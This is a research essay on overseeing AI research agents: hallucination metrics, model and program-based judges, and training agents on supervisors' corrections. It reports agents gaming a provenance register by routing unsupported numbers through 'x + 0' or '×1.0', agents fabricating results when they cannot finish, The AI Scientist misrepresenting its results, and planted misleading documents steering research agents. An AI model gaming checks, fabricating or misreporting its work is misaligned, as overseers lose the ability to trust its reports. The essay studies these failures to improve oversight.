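Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured how often research agents plan badly. They split the user's question into separate restrictions and the agent's plans into single actions. A model then reads each action beside the question, the earlier actions and the most relevant earlier findings. An action that departs from what the user meant is a deviation. One that looks sensible but rests on something the agent invented earlier is a propagated hallucination. The model also lists the restrictions that no action addressed. The score for "intent hallucination" adds two shares:

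$$\mathcal{H}_I = \frac{d}{n} + \frac{m}{q}$$

where $d$ of the agent's $n$ planned actions are deviations, and $m$ of the user's $q$ restrictions have no action that addresses them. Since the first term is a share of actions and the second a share of restrictions, they are easier to interpret separately. The second term shows whether the agent tried to address a restriction, which is weaker than showing that the answer meets it.

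### Looking up each claim

To check a claim in the final report, Zhan and colleagues start with the documents it cites. A program splits these into 15-sentence passages and selects up to five that best match the claim. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another decides the clear cases, and a larger language model decides the rest. If the cited documents don't support the claim, they search everything the agent retrieved. If they find support there, they classify the claim as a misattribution, meaning that the agent had evidence but cited the wrong page. If they find none, they classify it as a fabrication.

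Claims that the agent makes during the run get slightly different treatment. The checker compares them with all the retrieved documents, then with earlier claims that passed, so that it doesn't penalise a reasonable inference. The overall score is the share of claims with either fault:

$$\mathcal{H}_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabrication}}| + |C_{\text{misattribution}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|}$$

Distinguishing misattributed claims from fabricated ones is useful for corrective feedback. The agent has to find a new citation for a misattributed claim, but it has to delete a fabricated claim or find a source for it.

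This checker agreed with human labels on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a set of statements to verify against Wikipedia, and on 87.3% of claims in a scientific set. Agents' logs were harder to check. Two annotators reviewed 20 runs containing about 8,800 actions, claims and other units, and each pass took 25 to 50 hours. In the first round, they found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed, most of them serious. After two rounds of changes to the prompts, the rate fell to about 4%. It would probably be higher on new runs, since the annotators seem to have used the same 20 throughout.

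### What six research agents got wrong

Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial research agents and an open-source one from Salesforce on 100 questions. They chose 75 because two other agents had hallucinated heavily on them. They made the other 25 by changing a detail, such as a date, in solvable questions so that they had no correct answer. Because these questions were meant to provoke hallucinations, ordinary questions would probably produce lower hallucination rates.

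| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected restrictions | Deviating actions | Actions built on earlier hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

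(Grok's interface does not show its plans.)

Four of the six agents have almost the same total share of bad claims, between 22.0% and 22.8%, though the breakdown differs. The checker was wrong on 5% of FEVER claims and 13% of the scientific claims, so small differences between agents mean little. It also tends to label uncertain cases "supported", which may make the totals too low. It is fairly safe to conclude that every agent had a problem, but much less safe to rank them.

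Except for OpenAI's, the agents with visible plans neglected restrictions far more often than they took actions that deviated from the request. This helps plan checkers, because a missing restriction is one of the easier faults to spot when they have the question in front of them.

The study also counts a fault in which the agent invents nothing. "Noise-induced hallucination" means that the agent retrieved useful evidence and then ignored it. A program groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance. Each ignored group $c$ receives the penalty

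$$\mathcal{P}_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

where $S_c$ is the group's size, $R_c$ its rank, and $N_c$ the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent did use. Ignoring a group of three passages ranked second, while using four less relevant groups, costs 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. After division by an estimate of the worst possible total, scores ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce to 0.48 for Grok. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than an unsupported claim, since an agent may have good reason to ignore a page that is repetitive or unreliable.

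Half the questions had either a short answer or no answer, and the results on them show the danger of judging an agent only by how little it makes up. Salesforce's agent correctly reported that 20 of the 25 impossible questions had no answer, but it solved none of the 25 difficult questions that had one. Gemini's agent solved three difficult questions and never recognised an impossible one. OpenAI's solved seven and recognised seven. A supervisor that only objects to unsupported claims could push an agent towards refusing everything.

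### How early errors spread

Zhan and colleagues traced how one error leads to another by linking a later hallucination to an earlier one if the earlier claim implied it or if a planned action relied on it. They then divided each run into thirds. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third. Salesforce's agent had fewer of these early errors and made more than 40% of its errors in the last third.

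Some of the early clustering is unavoidable, because an early error has more time to lead to others. The links between errors are also only potential, since two false claims that agree may both come from the same misleading page. Only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions rested on earlier hallucinations, so these errors rarely led the agent to search for the wrong thing. They may spread more through the text, as the agent carries a false statement from one summary to the next.

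For the questions with short answers, the earliest error behind a wrong answer was often a fabrication in one of these summaries, which favours checking findings as they arrive. In *VeriTrace* (2026), a verifier compares each answer with the quoted evidence and corrects it before the agent can store it. The verifier in *PANINI-DR* (2026) checks whether the evidence supports the answer and rules out plausible alternatives. If the question is who was president when someone signed a document, a page showing that Ronald Reagan was once president isn't enough, because his term has to include the signing date. When a finding fails, the agent gets an explanation of what is missing and a limited number of retries.

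### Errors that only the history reveals

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that monitor industrial equipment. In one run, a user asked whether a chiller's water flow had shown any anomalies in a given week. The agent downloaded the right data and called the anomaly detector, which returned an empty result. A second agent, which wrote the summary, then reported anomalies. The answer was fluent and on topic, and only someone who checked the detector's output could tell that it had no basis.

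Their definition of hallucination is broader than invented content. Let $g_t$ be the agent's reasoning or action at step $t$, $\mathcal{E}_t$ the earlier tool results, $\mathcal{K}$ the task's requirements, and $\text{role}(a_t)$ the job of the agent taking the step. The step is a hallucination if it is inconsistent with any of these:

$$h = (g_t \not\models \mathcal{E}_t) \vee (g_t \not\models \mathcal{K}) \vee (g_t \not\models \text{role}(a_t))$$

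They divide hallucinations into five types, which differ in what a checker needs to see to catch them. Human reviewers labelled the errors in 225 runs, and the last column shows how many of those errors a model judge also caught.

| Type | What goes wrong | What a checker needs | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A claim contradicts the data | The step itself | 50 of 65 |
| Referential | The agent refers to an earlier result or item that never existed | The history | 3 of 17 |
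| Logical | A conclusion does not follow from its premises | The history | 4 of 21 |
| Procedural | The agent skips a required step or claims to have done it | The prescribed workflow | 78 of 95 |
| Scope | An agent acts outside its role | Each agent's role | 32 of 48 |

The judge missed about four in five of the errors that depend on the history, even though its prompt included the expected answer. A judge with better instructions might have caught more. The prompt describes referential errors as mentions of things that do not exist, with no instruction to trace each reference to an earlier step. It has sections for the agent's thinking and final response but no separate one for tool results. The numbers of referential and logical errors are also small.

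A simple yes-or-no score doesn't show this weakness clearly. The judge flagged 141 of the 153 runs in which people found a hallucination, but also 36 of the 71 in which they found none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.855, compared with 0.812 for flagging every run.

### How many errors model judges find

Giving each judge a narrower job seems to help. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used separate judges for the quality of the plan, adherence to it, choice of tools, tool calls, logical consistency and efficiency. (GPA stands for goal, plan, action.) The main test used 59 runs of a research agent, in which experts had marked 281 errors. Three people then checked whether the judges' output identified each error and pointed to the right place in the log.

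The six specialised judges together identified 267 errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). A single general judge identified 154 (55%) and located 138 (49%), even when given a description of how the agent worked. The specialised judges caught all 129 errors that experts had rated as high-impact and 46 of the 57 rated as low-impact.

The 95% figure counts an error as caught if any judge finds it, so adding judges can only raise it, though each judge also adds false alarms. Of the tool-call judge's objections, 88% matched an error that the experts had marked, compared with 37% for the plan-quality judge. The plan-quality judge caught 10 of 14 planning errors, which is a small sample. Jia and colleagues noticed that some unmatched objections were correct and the experts had missed the error, so the true precision is probably higher. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a match. When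 a model decided whether an objection matched an error, the share of tool-call errors caught fell from 96.9% to 78.6%, with the same judge prompts.

The judges also scored each run on every dimension, using a three-level scale, and their scores matched a person's 73% of the time. Agreement was 88% for logical consistency, 70% for plan quality and only 36% for efficiency. The plan-quality judge was the least consistent when it scored the same run repeatedly. People can reasonably disagree about whether a plan was good, whereas it is fairly clear whether a tool call was valid.

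These judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Newer models still struggle when nobody has defined the error in advance, partly because the monitor has to guess what the user cares about. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took real coding sessions, stopped each one just before the user objected to something, and asked eight models which of the agent's decisions the user should check. The best score for identifying the decision was about 0.52 out of 1. Organising the log into behaviours linked to their evidence improved most models' scores, which suggests that some failures came from losing track of a long record.

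### What a program can verify

A program can compare two numbers without losing track of them, and an agent's arguments can't change the result. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built around such checks for agents that calculate the properties of materials. The system stores every tool result in a permanent register under its own identifier. When an agent uses a registered value, it must give both the value and the identifier, and a program checks whether they match.

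The plan gets similar treatment. Each step names the tool the agent must use, and the program checks afterwards that the agent called it. If the step produces a report, the program also checks that the report includes every required quantity and that each one equals the registered result it cites. If not, the program deletes the report and gives the agent an explanation of the failure, and the agent tries again. This would stop an agent from reporting a figure that no tool had produced.

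Agents found a way round the register during development. One passed an unsupported value through the calculation x + 0, which gave the value a valid record. In a later run, the agent needed a setting that its tests had not yet justified, so it submitted the number to the maths tool, first unchanged and then multiplied by 1.0. A model judge blocked both attempts because the calculation added no information. The program could not detect this, though it could confirm where the number came from.

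The same study includes an example of a right answer from unsound work. Without these checks, the system calculated how strongly carbon monoxide prefers one site on a platinum surface to another, and came within 0.2% of a human expert's result even though only 81% of the essential steps had succeeded. The errors partly cancelled when the system subtracted one energy from another. With the checks on, every essential step succeeded, but the system used about 13 times as many input tokens.

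The judges in DREAMS ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the agents on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a stronger model was supervising a weaker one. That advantage may not have been essential, since Sonnet 4.5 was one of five judge models tested on 145 cases, and each made between 4 and 17 mistakes. Wang, Huang and colleagues had refined the judges' rules on similar cases, and they expect other fields to need new rules. They also note that the system does not establish that a result is physically correct, because a perfectly documented calculation can still use a bad theory.

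### Turning requirements into logic

In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions and extracts the answers from the log, with ordinary code reading any structured data. The model then writes the requirements as logical formulas in a language called Dafny, and a solver called Z3 determines whether they all hold.

Their example is a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and the rule that, if the traveller flies, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The solver checks

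$$(750 \le 800) \wedge \left(\text{flight} \Rightarrow \text{check-in} \ge \text{arrival}\right)$$

and rejects the trip because 15 March is before 16 March. The verdict is correct, but the formula isn't quite what the user asked for. A hotel booked from 20 March would satisfy it and leave the traveller without a room for four nights. The solver can guarantee that the conclusion follows from the formula and the extracted facts, while a model still has to get both of those right. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors come from these two stages.

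With Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying model, the method was on average 16.6 percentage points more accurate than a plain model judge at detecting faulty runs. On a test of everyday tasks such as travel and food delivery, it scored between 64% and 82%, depending on the agent. A judge that wrote Python checks scored between 62% and 76%, so much of the gain on that test may come from using a program of any kind for the comparison. These scores measure agreement with a majority vote of three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5.

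The most interesting result for scalable oversight concerns agents that fabricate results when they cannot finish a task. A judge with 7 billion parameters detected this fabrication more than 90% of the time in agents with 72 billion parameters. The accuracy of ordinary model judges fell to between 62% and 71% on agents of that size. This is good evidence that a weak supervisor can catch a stronger agent when the record contains the answer. A small model can detect that no download took place, however convincingly the agent describes the file. A solver would help it much less if the agent had downloaded the file but misunderstood the science in it.

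### When a supported claim is false

All these methods compare the agent's work with its evidence or instructions, and the evidence may be wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted misleading documents among the search results of research agents. Each document looked credible and argued for a conclusion the researchers had confirmed was false. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when no document was planted, but an average of 54.7% did when one was. A claim-by-claim check would find such a claim well supported and correctly cited.

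The agents' models could recognise the falsehoods when that was their only task. The study used only documents that five models with access to search had all judged misleading, and three of those models also powered the agents that went on to believe the documents. This is a point in favour of a separate supervisor, which can check whether a source is true without also trying to finish a report.

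Zhu and colleagues tried something close to this by having a second agent, running on the same model, verify and correct the finished report claim by claim. This reduced the number of false conclusions but did not eliminate them. The second agent searched the same pool of documents, including the planted ones. A document that appeared just before the first agent wrote its report did much more damage than one that appeared earlier, so checking only the early findings would not be enough. Late documents may have done more damage because the agent had less chance to come across anything that contradicted them.

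More searching doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single plausible document misled agents, sometimes even after they had retrieved decisive evidence against it. A supervisor that stops at the first supporting passage would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the supervisor would also have to look for contradictions and decide which source to believe, which can require knowledge of the subject.

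Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should make their reports easier to check by linking every important claim to the passage that supports it. They call this goal claim-level auditability. An ordinary log records which pages the agent opened, but a reader still has to work out which page supports which sentence. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring how many claims have such links, whether the links are sound, whether the report shows conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes. The proposed links would show a supervisor which passage to check for each important claim, but they would not make a bad source reliable.

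Better citations alone would not fix some failures. An automated research system called The AI Scientist set out to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method raised accuracy but used more computation, yet the paper it wrote presented this as improved efficiency. A reviewing agent that checks only whether the paper agrees with its own results can miss this, because the accuracy figures are real. It has to compare the conclusion with the original goal, as a plan checker compares the plan with the goal at the start. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, no current benchmark covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage behind it and the reliability of the source.

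## Training an agent on a supervisor's corrections

A supervisor that corrects an agent during its runs has to keep doing so for as long as people use the agent. Training the agent on the corrections might remove that need. An expert's own successful runs would be the simplest training data, but they rarely show the situations in which a weaker agent needs help. For example, an expert asked about the Birch 80 heat pump doesn't open the data sheet for the Birch 60, so an agent trained only on expert runs gets no examples of noticing the wrong page and going back.

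Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a video game kart round a track floating in space by imitating a human player. More laps of human driving didn't make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show the program how to recover from mistakes. Another program, which played Super Mario Bros., kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert it imitated always jumped well before reaching one, so the training data had no examples of getting free. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states a student reaches by its own actions.

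### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues proposed a solution called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student reaches.

1. Collect some runs by the expert and train a first student to imitate them.
2. Let the student act. In early rounds the expert may choose some of the actions, but its share has to shrink towards zero.
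3. For every state in these runs, record the expert's action.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever student does best on validation runs.

The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, with one lap of driving per round. With an earlier method that also trained in rounds, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The algorithm was used with a privileged teacher from the start. The Mario expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, while the student saw only features of the screen.

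### Why mistakes can compound

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected cost of a run of $T$ steps when $\pi$ chooses the actions, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. Suppose that a student trained by plain imitation disagrees with the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The student has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about $\epsilon$. After that mistake it may be in a state unlike anything in its training data, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to $T$. For DAgger, the guarantee is

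$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any one student could achieve across all the states visited in training. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Since the student has trained on the kinds of states it reaches, it makes about $T\epsilon_N$ mistakes, each costing at most $u$.

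For a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, the first bound on the extra cost is 10. If the expert could correct any mistake at a cost of 3, the second bound is 0.3, ignoring the constant. But this advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

The quadratic growth is also only a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth if it uses log loss, which penalises the student for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their proof assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the student uses the same parameters at every step, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Under these conditions, DAgger has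 no general advantage.

Language models do train with log loss and use the same parameters at every step. But they usually choose actions partly at random, and a small student can't be expected to reproduce a much larger teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable for experts that act at random. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a language-model agent learns more from corrections than from extra demonstrations.

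### Corrections that the student can use

In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) point out that correcting a student can be harder than doing the task. If the student has put the wrong object in the microwave, the teacher has to realise that it must come out before the right one can go in. Their method, LEAP, makes this easier by giving the teacher privileged information, such as the locations of objects in ALFWorld's household tasks.

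The student first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the training tasks. When a run fails, the teacher reads the student's history, reasoning and actions alongside the privileged facts, selects steps to correct, and rewrites the reasoning and action at each one. The student trains on these corrections and tries again. At test time, the student has neither the teacher nor the privileged facts.

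With GPT-4o as the teacher, the best students achieved these results. (InterCode Bash consists of file-handling tasks on a command line, and WebShop gives a score out of 100 with partial credit.)

| Test | Student | Before corrections | After corrections | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop | Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode Bash | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
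| InterCode Bash | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

GPT-4o took these tests without the privileged information it had as a teacher, so the students that outscored it in the table beat a less informed version of their teacher. Progress was also uneven. On ALFWorld, the success rate fell from 91.0% after one round of corrections to 83.6% after two, then rose to 91.8% after three.

Privileged information can help a teacher train a student, but using it too freely can make the student worse. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five versions of the teacher's instructions, each allowing freer use of the hidden facts, and trained a student for one round with each. The student's success rate was 73.1% when the teacher used none of the facts and about 91% at the middle level. At the highest level it fell to 5.2%, below the 65.7% that the student had achieved before any corrections.

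The teacher's corrections on a kettle task suggest why. At the middle level, the teacher tells the student to try a particular stove burner because kettles are often found on burners or countertops. The student can apply that reasoning in another house. At the highest level, the teacher sends the student to the same burner "as it contains the kettle", which the student has no way of knowing. In the next house the kettle may be in a cabinet, and the student cannot see any difference between the two houses at the start. It can therefore only learn to guess, and it learns to state its guess as a fact.

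The guarantee for LEAP includes a term for this problem. With $J$ now standing for reward, so that higher is better, and $\pi^E$ for the privileged teacher,

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H\left(\epsilon_R + \gamma\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the realizability gap, which measures how far even the best student must differ from the teacher because it lacks access to the hidden facts. $H$ is the largest loss in performance that a single departure from the teacher's action can cause, and $\gamma$ is a learning error that shrinks with more rounds. Relying more on hidden facts can improve the teacher's performance, but it widens the realizability gap. Further training of the student reduces only $\gamma$.

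The hidden facts also helped little when the teacher gave complete demonstrations. A student that imitated full runs by an informed teacher succeeded only 42.5% of the time, although the teacher had instructions not to reveal what it knew. When this student succeeded, it needed 8.4 actions on average, compared with 10.1 for a student after one round of LEAP. But its teacher never had to deal with a failed search, so the student tended to get lost after one.

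### Handing the run to the teacher

A teacher can also correct a student by taking over. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model start fixing a software bug, then replaced it with a stronger model, the teacher, at a random point in the first 30 or so turns. The teacher received the history in its own format, with no indication that another model had written it, and continued until the run ended. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the teacher's turns. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found and fixed it.

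The larger student model had 32 billion parameters and already solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Training it on 3,000 complete runs by the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised this to 36.0%. Training it on a mixture of 961 complete runs and 961 takeovers raised it to 39.0%, with about a third less data.

When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32B student on its own opening turns, it scored 31.8%, losing nearly all the benefit. They removed runs in which the agent had repeated itself over and over, for example by reading the same file in small pieces, even though these runs had passed the tests. Such runs made up less than 4% of the 32B student's data, but leaving them in reduced its score by 3.6 points.

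A takeover follows DAgger only partly, because the states after the switch result from the teacher's actions. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original. At every turn, its training program randomly carries out either the student's action or the teacher's, but it always records the teacher's action as the one to learn. The teacher acts often at first, which keeps a weak student from getting stuck, and less often as training goes on.

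The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved. In on-policy distillation, the strongest existing method tested, the student completes each run alone and then learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token the student wrote.

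| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Takeover partway through | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-level DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. These gaps amount to about 18 and 17 of the 466 tasks that would run, so their exact size is uncertain, but the top three methods ranked in the same order for both students. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because that student trained on only 293 tasks, while the others trained on 2,338.

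Li, Qiang and colleagues also found direct signs of covariate shift. They let 4B students act alone and measured how far the students' choices diverged from the teacher's in the states the students reached. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With turn-level DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

### Rewinding a bad step

All these methods leave the student's mistake in the run and teach the student what to do next. *ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes the mistake. During training, a critic rates each step from 0 to 10 after seeing its result. If the rating is 3 or lower, the program rewinds the agent and its environment. A model that has read the critique then writes a better action as a demonstration, and the run continues from there. Reinforcement learning uses equal numbers of these assisted runs and ordinary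 ones, so the student also gets feedback on how it performs without help.

For search questions, ProCeedRL trained Qwen3-8B with a much larger DeepSeek model as the critic. The baseline was the same kind of reinforcement learning without a critic, and it used about as much computation to generate runs. ProCeedRL scored higher on all five sets of questions, by 2.8 to 5.9 points.

On ALFWorld, the student acted as its own critic. In unfamiliar households, the 8B student scored 55.2%, compared with 53.2% for its baseline, while a 1.7B student did slightly worse than its baseline. Training the 8B student simply to imitate the successful assisted runs raised its score to 59.0%.

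The untrained 8B student scored 47.1% alone and 69.2% with its own live criticism and rewinding. Training preserved about half of that gain once the critic was removed. The other half may have been lost because the critic sees the result of an action before the program undoes it. If the agent opens an empty drawer and the program rewinds, the critic's advice can depend on the drawer being empty, which the agent has not yet discovered. This resembles the hidden facts in LEAP.

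Too much intervention did harm, as it did with critics that interrupt live runs. When Gao and colleagues rewound about twice as many steps on the search questions, the trained student fell below the baseline on three of the five sets. They found that rewriting helped most when the original step was poor, and could make a good step worse. They acknowledge that improvement isn't guaranteed, since either the rating or the rewritten action may be wrong.

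### How few corrections are enough

If correcting good steps does harm, it may be better to train only on corrections that change the outcome. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for steps where a different action would have turned a failed run into a success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternatives at every step of a failed run, then scores them and the student's original action. If the original scores poorly and an alternative scores well, the student itself continues from the alternative to the end of the task. The original action and the alternative become a training pair only if the student then gets the right answer.

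This final check removes accurate corrections that don't help the student. The Caddie critic's training similarly gave no reward for advice its agent couldn't use. Some unhelpful corrections can still pass by chance, because a student that failed once might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction.

The student, an 8B research agent, improved from 35.9% to 49.5% on 103 questions from GAIA. The best competing method, which also used final results to judge individual steps, reached 44.6%. Without the check that kept only corrections that worked, the training set grew from 671 pairs to 4,126, but the student scored only 43.6%.

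Li, Zeng and colleagues report that their method supervises only 16% of steps. The figure matches the share of the 4,126 pairs that survived the check, so the share of all steps may be smaller. The method reduces the amount of training data but not the amount of supervision, because the larger model still has to examine every step of each failed run. Building the training set also took 19% more tokens than a method that scored every step.

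*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) measures the cost of the teacher's work more directly. In its experiments, a student that has already learned from some full demonstrations starts a task, and a much larger teacher takes over at a random step. Some teachers stop after a few steps, while others finish the task. The table compares the shortest takeovers that clearly improved on the original student with the best result from full demonstrations alone. (OpenThoughts-TB-Dev has 70 command-line tasks, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.)

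| Test | Teacher's steps per takeover | Gain in points | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev | 3 | 5.4 (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | Until the task ends | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

The case for short takeovers is good on the first two tests but weaker on ALFWorld, where stopping after five steps used 22% fewer teacher tokens than finishing the task but may have slightly reduced accuracy. A single step was usually too short. On the command-line tasks, taking three steps instead of one raised the score by 7.8 points and used only 11% more tokens, because the teacher has to read the whole history before taking even one step.

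The short takeovers needed no check on whether the teacher succeeded, and filtering out failures had no consistent effect on accuracy. Checking did help in Critical Step Optimization, but its training signal is different. A takeover only gives the student something to imitate, while a preference pair also teaches it to avoid its original action, which is harmful if that action was fine. When answers were available, using them to take over only in runs that the student had failed, and to keep only the teacher's successes, cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. Training the student on just the first few steps of each takeover gave about the same accuracy as training it on unfiltered full takeovers.

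### When the teacher is stronger or better informed

Most of these teachers were much larger than their students, so the experiments show that corrections can pass on an ability efficiently, but they don't show that corrections work when no available supervisor has the ability.

The guarantees don't cover a student that is already better than its expert. DAgger's bound only limits how much worse the student can be than the expert, so training a better student to copy the expert's actions could make it worse. The same is true of LEAP, whose bound is relative to the informed teacher, not the uninformed GPT-4o that some students beat.

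Experiments in which a model taught itself are more informative. On ALFWorld, Choudhury and Sodhi replaced GPT-4o as the teacher with the student's own 8B model, gave it the privileged facts, and after two rounds reached 91.8%, the same as with GPT-4o. On WebShop, self-teaching raised the score only from 29.4 to 39.8, far short of the 61.8 reached with GPT-4o. The privileged facts in ALFWorld, such as where the kettle is, make the right action fairly obvious, whereas WebShop's list of the right product's features still leaves the teacher to work out how the student should search. When Li, Zeng and colleagues took the better actions from the student instead of Claude, they got about half the improvement, a rise to 42.7%. Claude still did the scoring, and successes were confirmed against known answers.

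A supervisor doesn't always have to be stronger than the agent if it has the right information. A simulator can provide that information for household tasks, but no one has it for an unanswered research question. Hindsight is a more realistic source. A supervisor that knows which tests a program failed can correct the step that caused the failure, even if it couldn't have written the program. This works only if the failure is visible, and a persuasive report may show no sign that its conclusion is false.

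None of these experiments trained a student using a weaker teacher that had no access to hidden facts or known results. ProCeedRL's live self-criticism on ALFWorld comes closest, since it needed no answers and no stronger model, but the critic was as capable as the agent and could undo actions after seeing their effects. This kind of training would also be difficult for a weaker teacher, because the teacher has to produce a better action than the student's. Recognising a better action may be easier than producing one, which is a reason to study weak critics of strong models and to have supervisors score the student's steps instead of rewriting them.

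## Rewarding steps instead of correcting them

A supervisor can score an agent's steps without knowing what the agent should have done instead, which makes scoring attractive when the agent is more capable than the supervisor. The usual tool is a process reward model, whose scores can help pick out successful runs. The scores are a less dependable safety measure when an agent trains on them, because the agent may learn to earn high scores in unintended ways.

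### From labels to scores

A process reward model is usually an ordinary language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. It reads the task and the run so far, and estimates the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. A person or a stronger model has labelled each training step as correct ($y_t = 1$) or incorrect ($y_t = 0$), and training reduces the average of

$$-\left[y_t \ln p_t + (1-y_t)\ln(1-p_t)\right]$$

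This penalty rises steeply when the model is confident and wrong. For a wrong step, the penalty is 0.7 if the model gave it a 50% chance of being correct and 4.6 if the model gave it 99%. An outcome reward model has the same design but learns from one label for the whole run.

Developers can use the scores to choose the best of several finished runs, which leaves the agent unchanged. They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

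A score doesn't include the better action, so an agent that searches for the wrong heat pump has to find the right search by chance. If it uses the right model number only 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that it never does so in 16 attempts, in which case training on the scores can only make some wrong searches more likely than others. The score also leaves out the supervisor's reason, so if a search gets 0.2, nobody can tell whether the supervisor objected to the model number or the website, or check whether the objection was sound.

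In return, an agent that trains on scores can find a better step than the supervisor could have suggested, if the supervisor recognises it as better.

### The evidence from mathematics

Uesato and colleagues found that step-level feedback reduced faulty reasoning in grade-school mathematics but hardly changed how often the final answers were right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear improvement in final answers too. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. Two reward models then chose among many candidate solutions to each test problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers.

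The two findings are compatible. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and many more labels, so step labels had more room to help. They also trained their reward models on different sets of solutions, which makes the six-point gap hard to interpret. But step labels still did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

### Choosing between an agent's runs

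Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) built *ToolComp*, a set of 485 questions that require an agent to chain calls to tools for web search, weather records, stock prices and Python code, among others. To label the steps, they had a model write a plan and then carry it out. A person marked each step as correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones. The model then continued from the rewritten step. This paired each incorrect step with a better one from the same point in the run.

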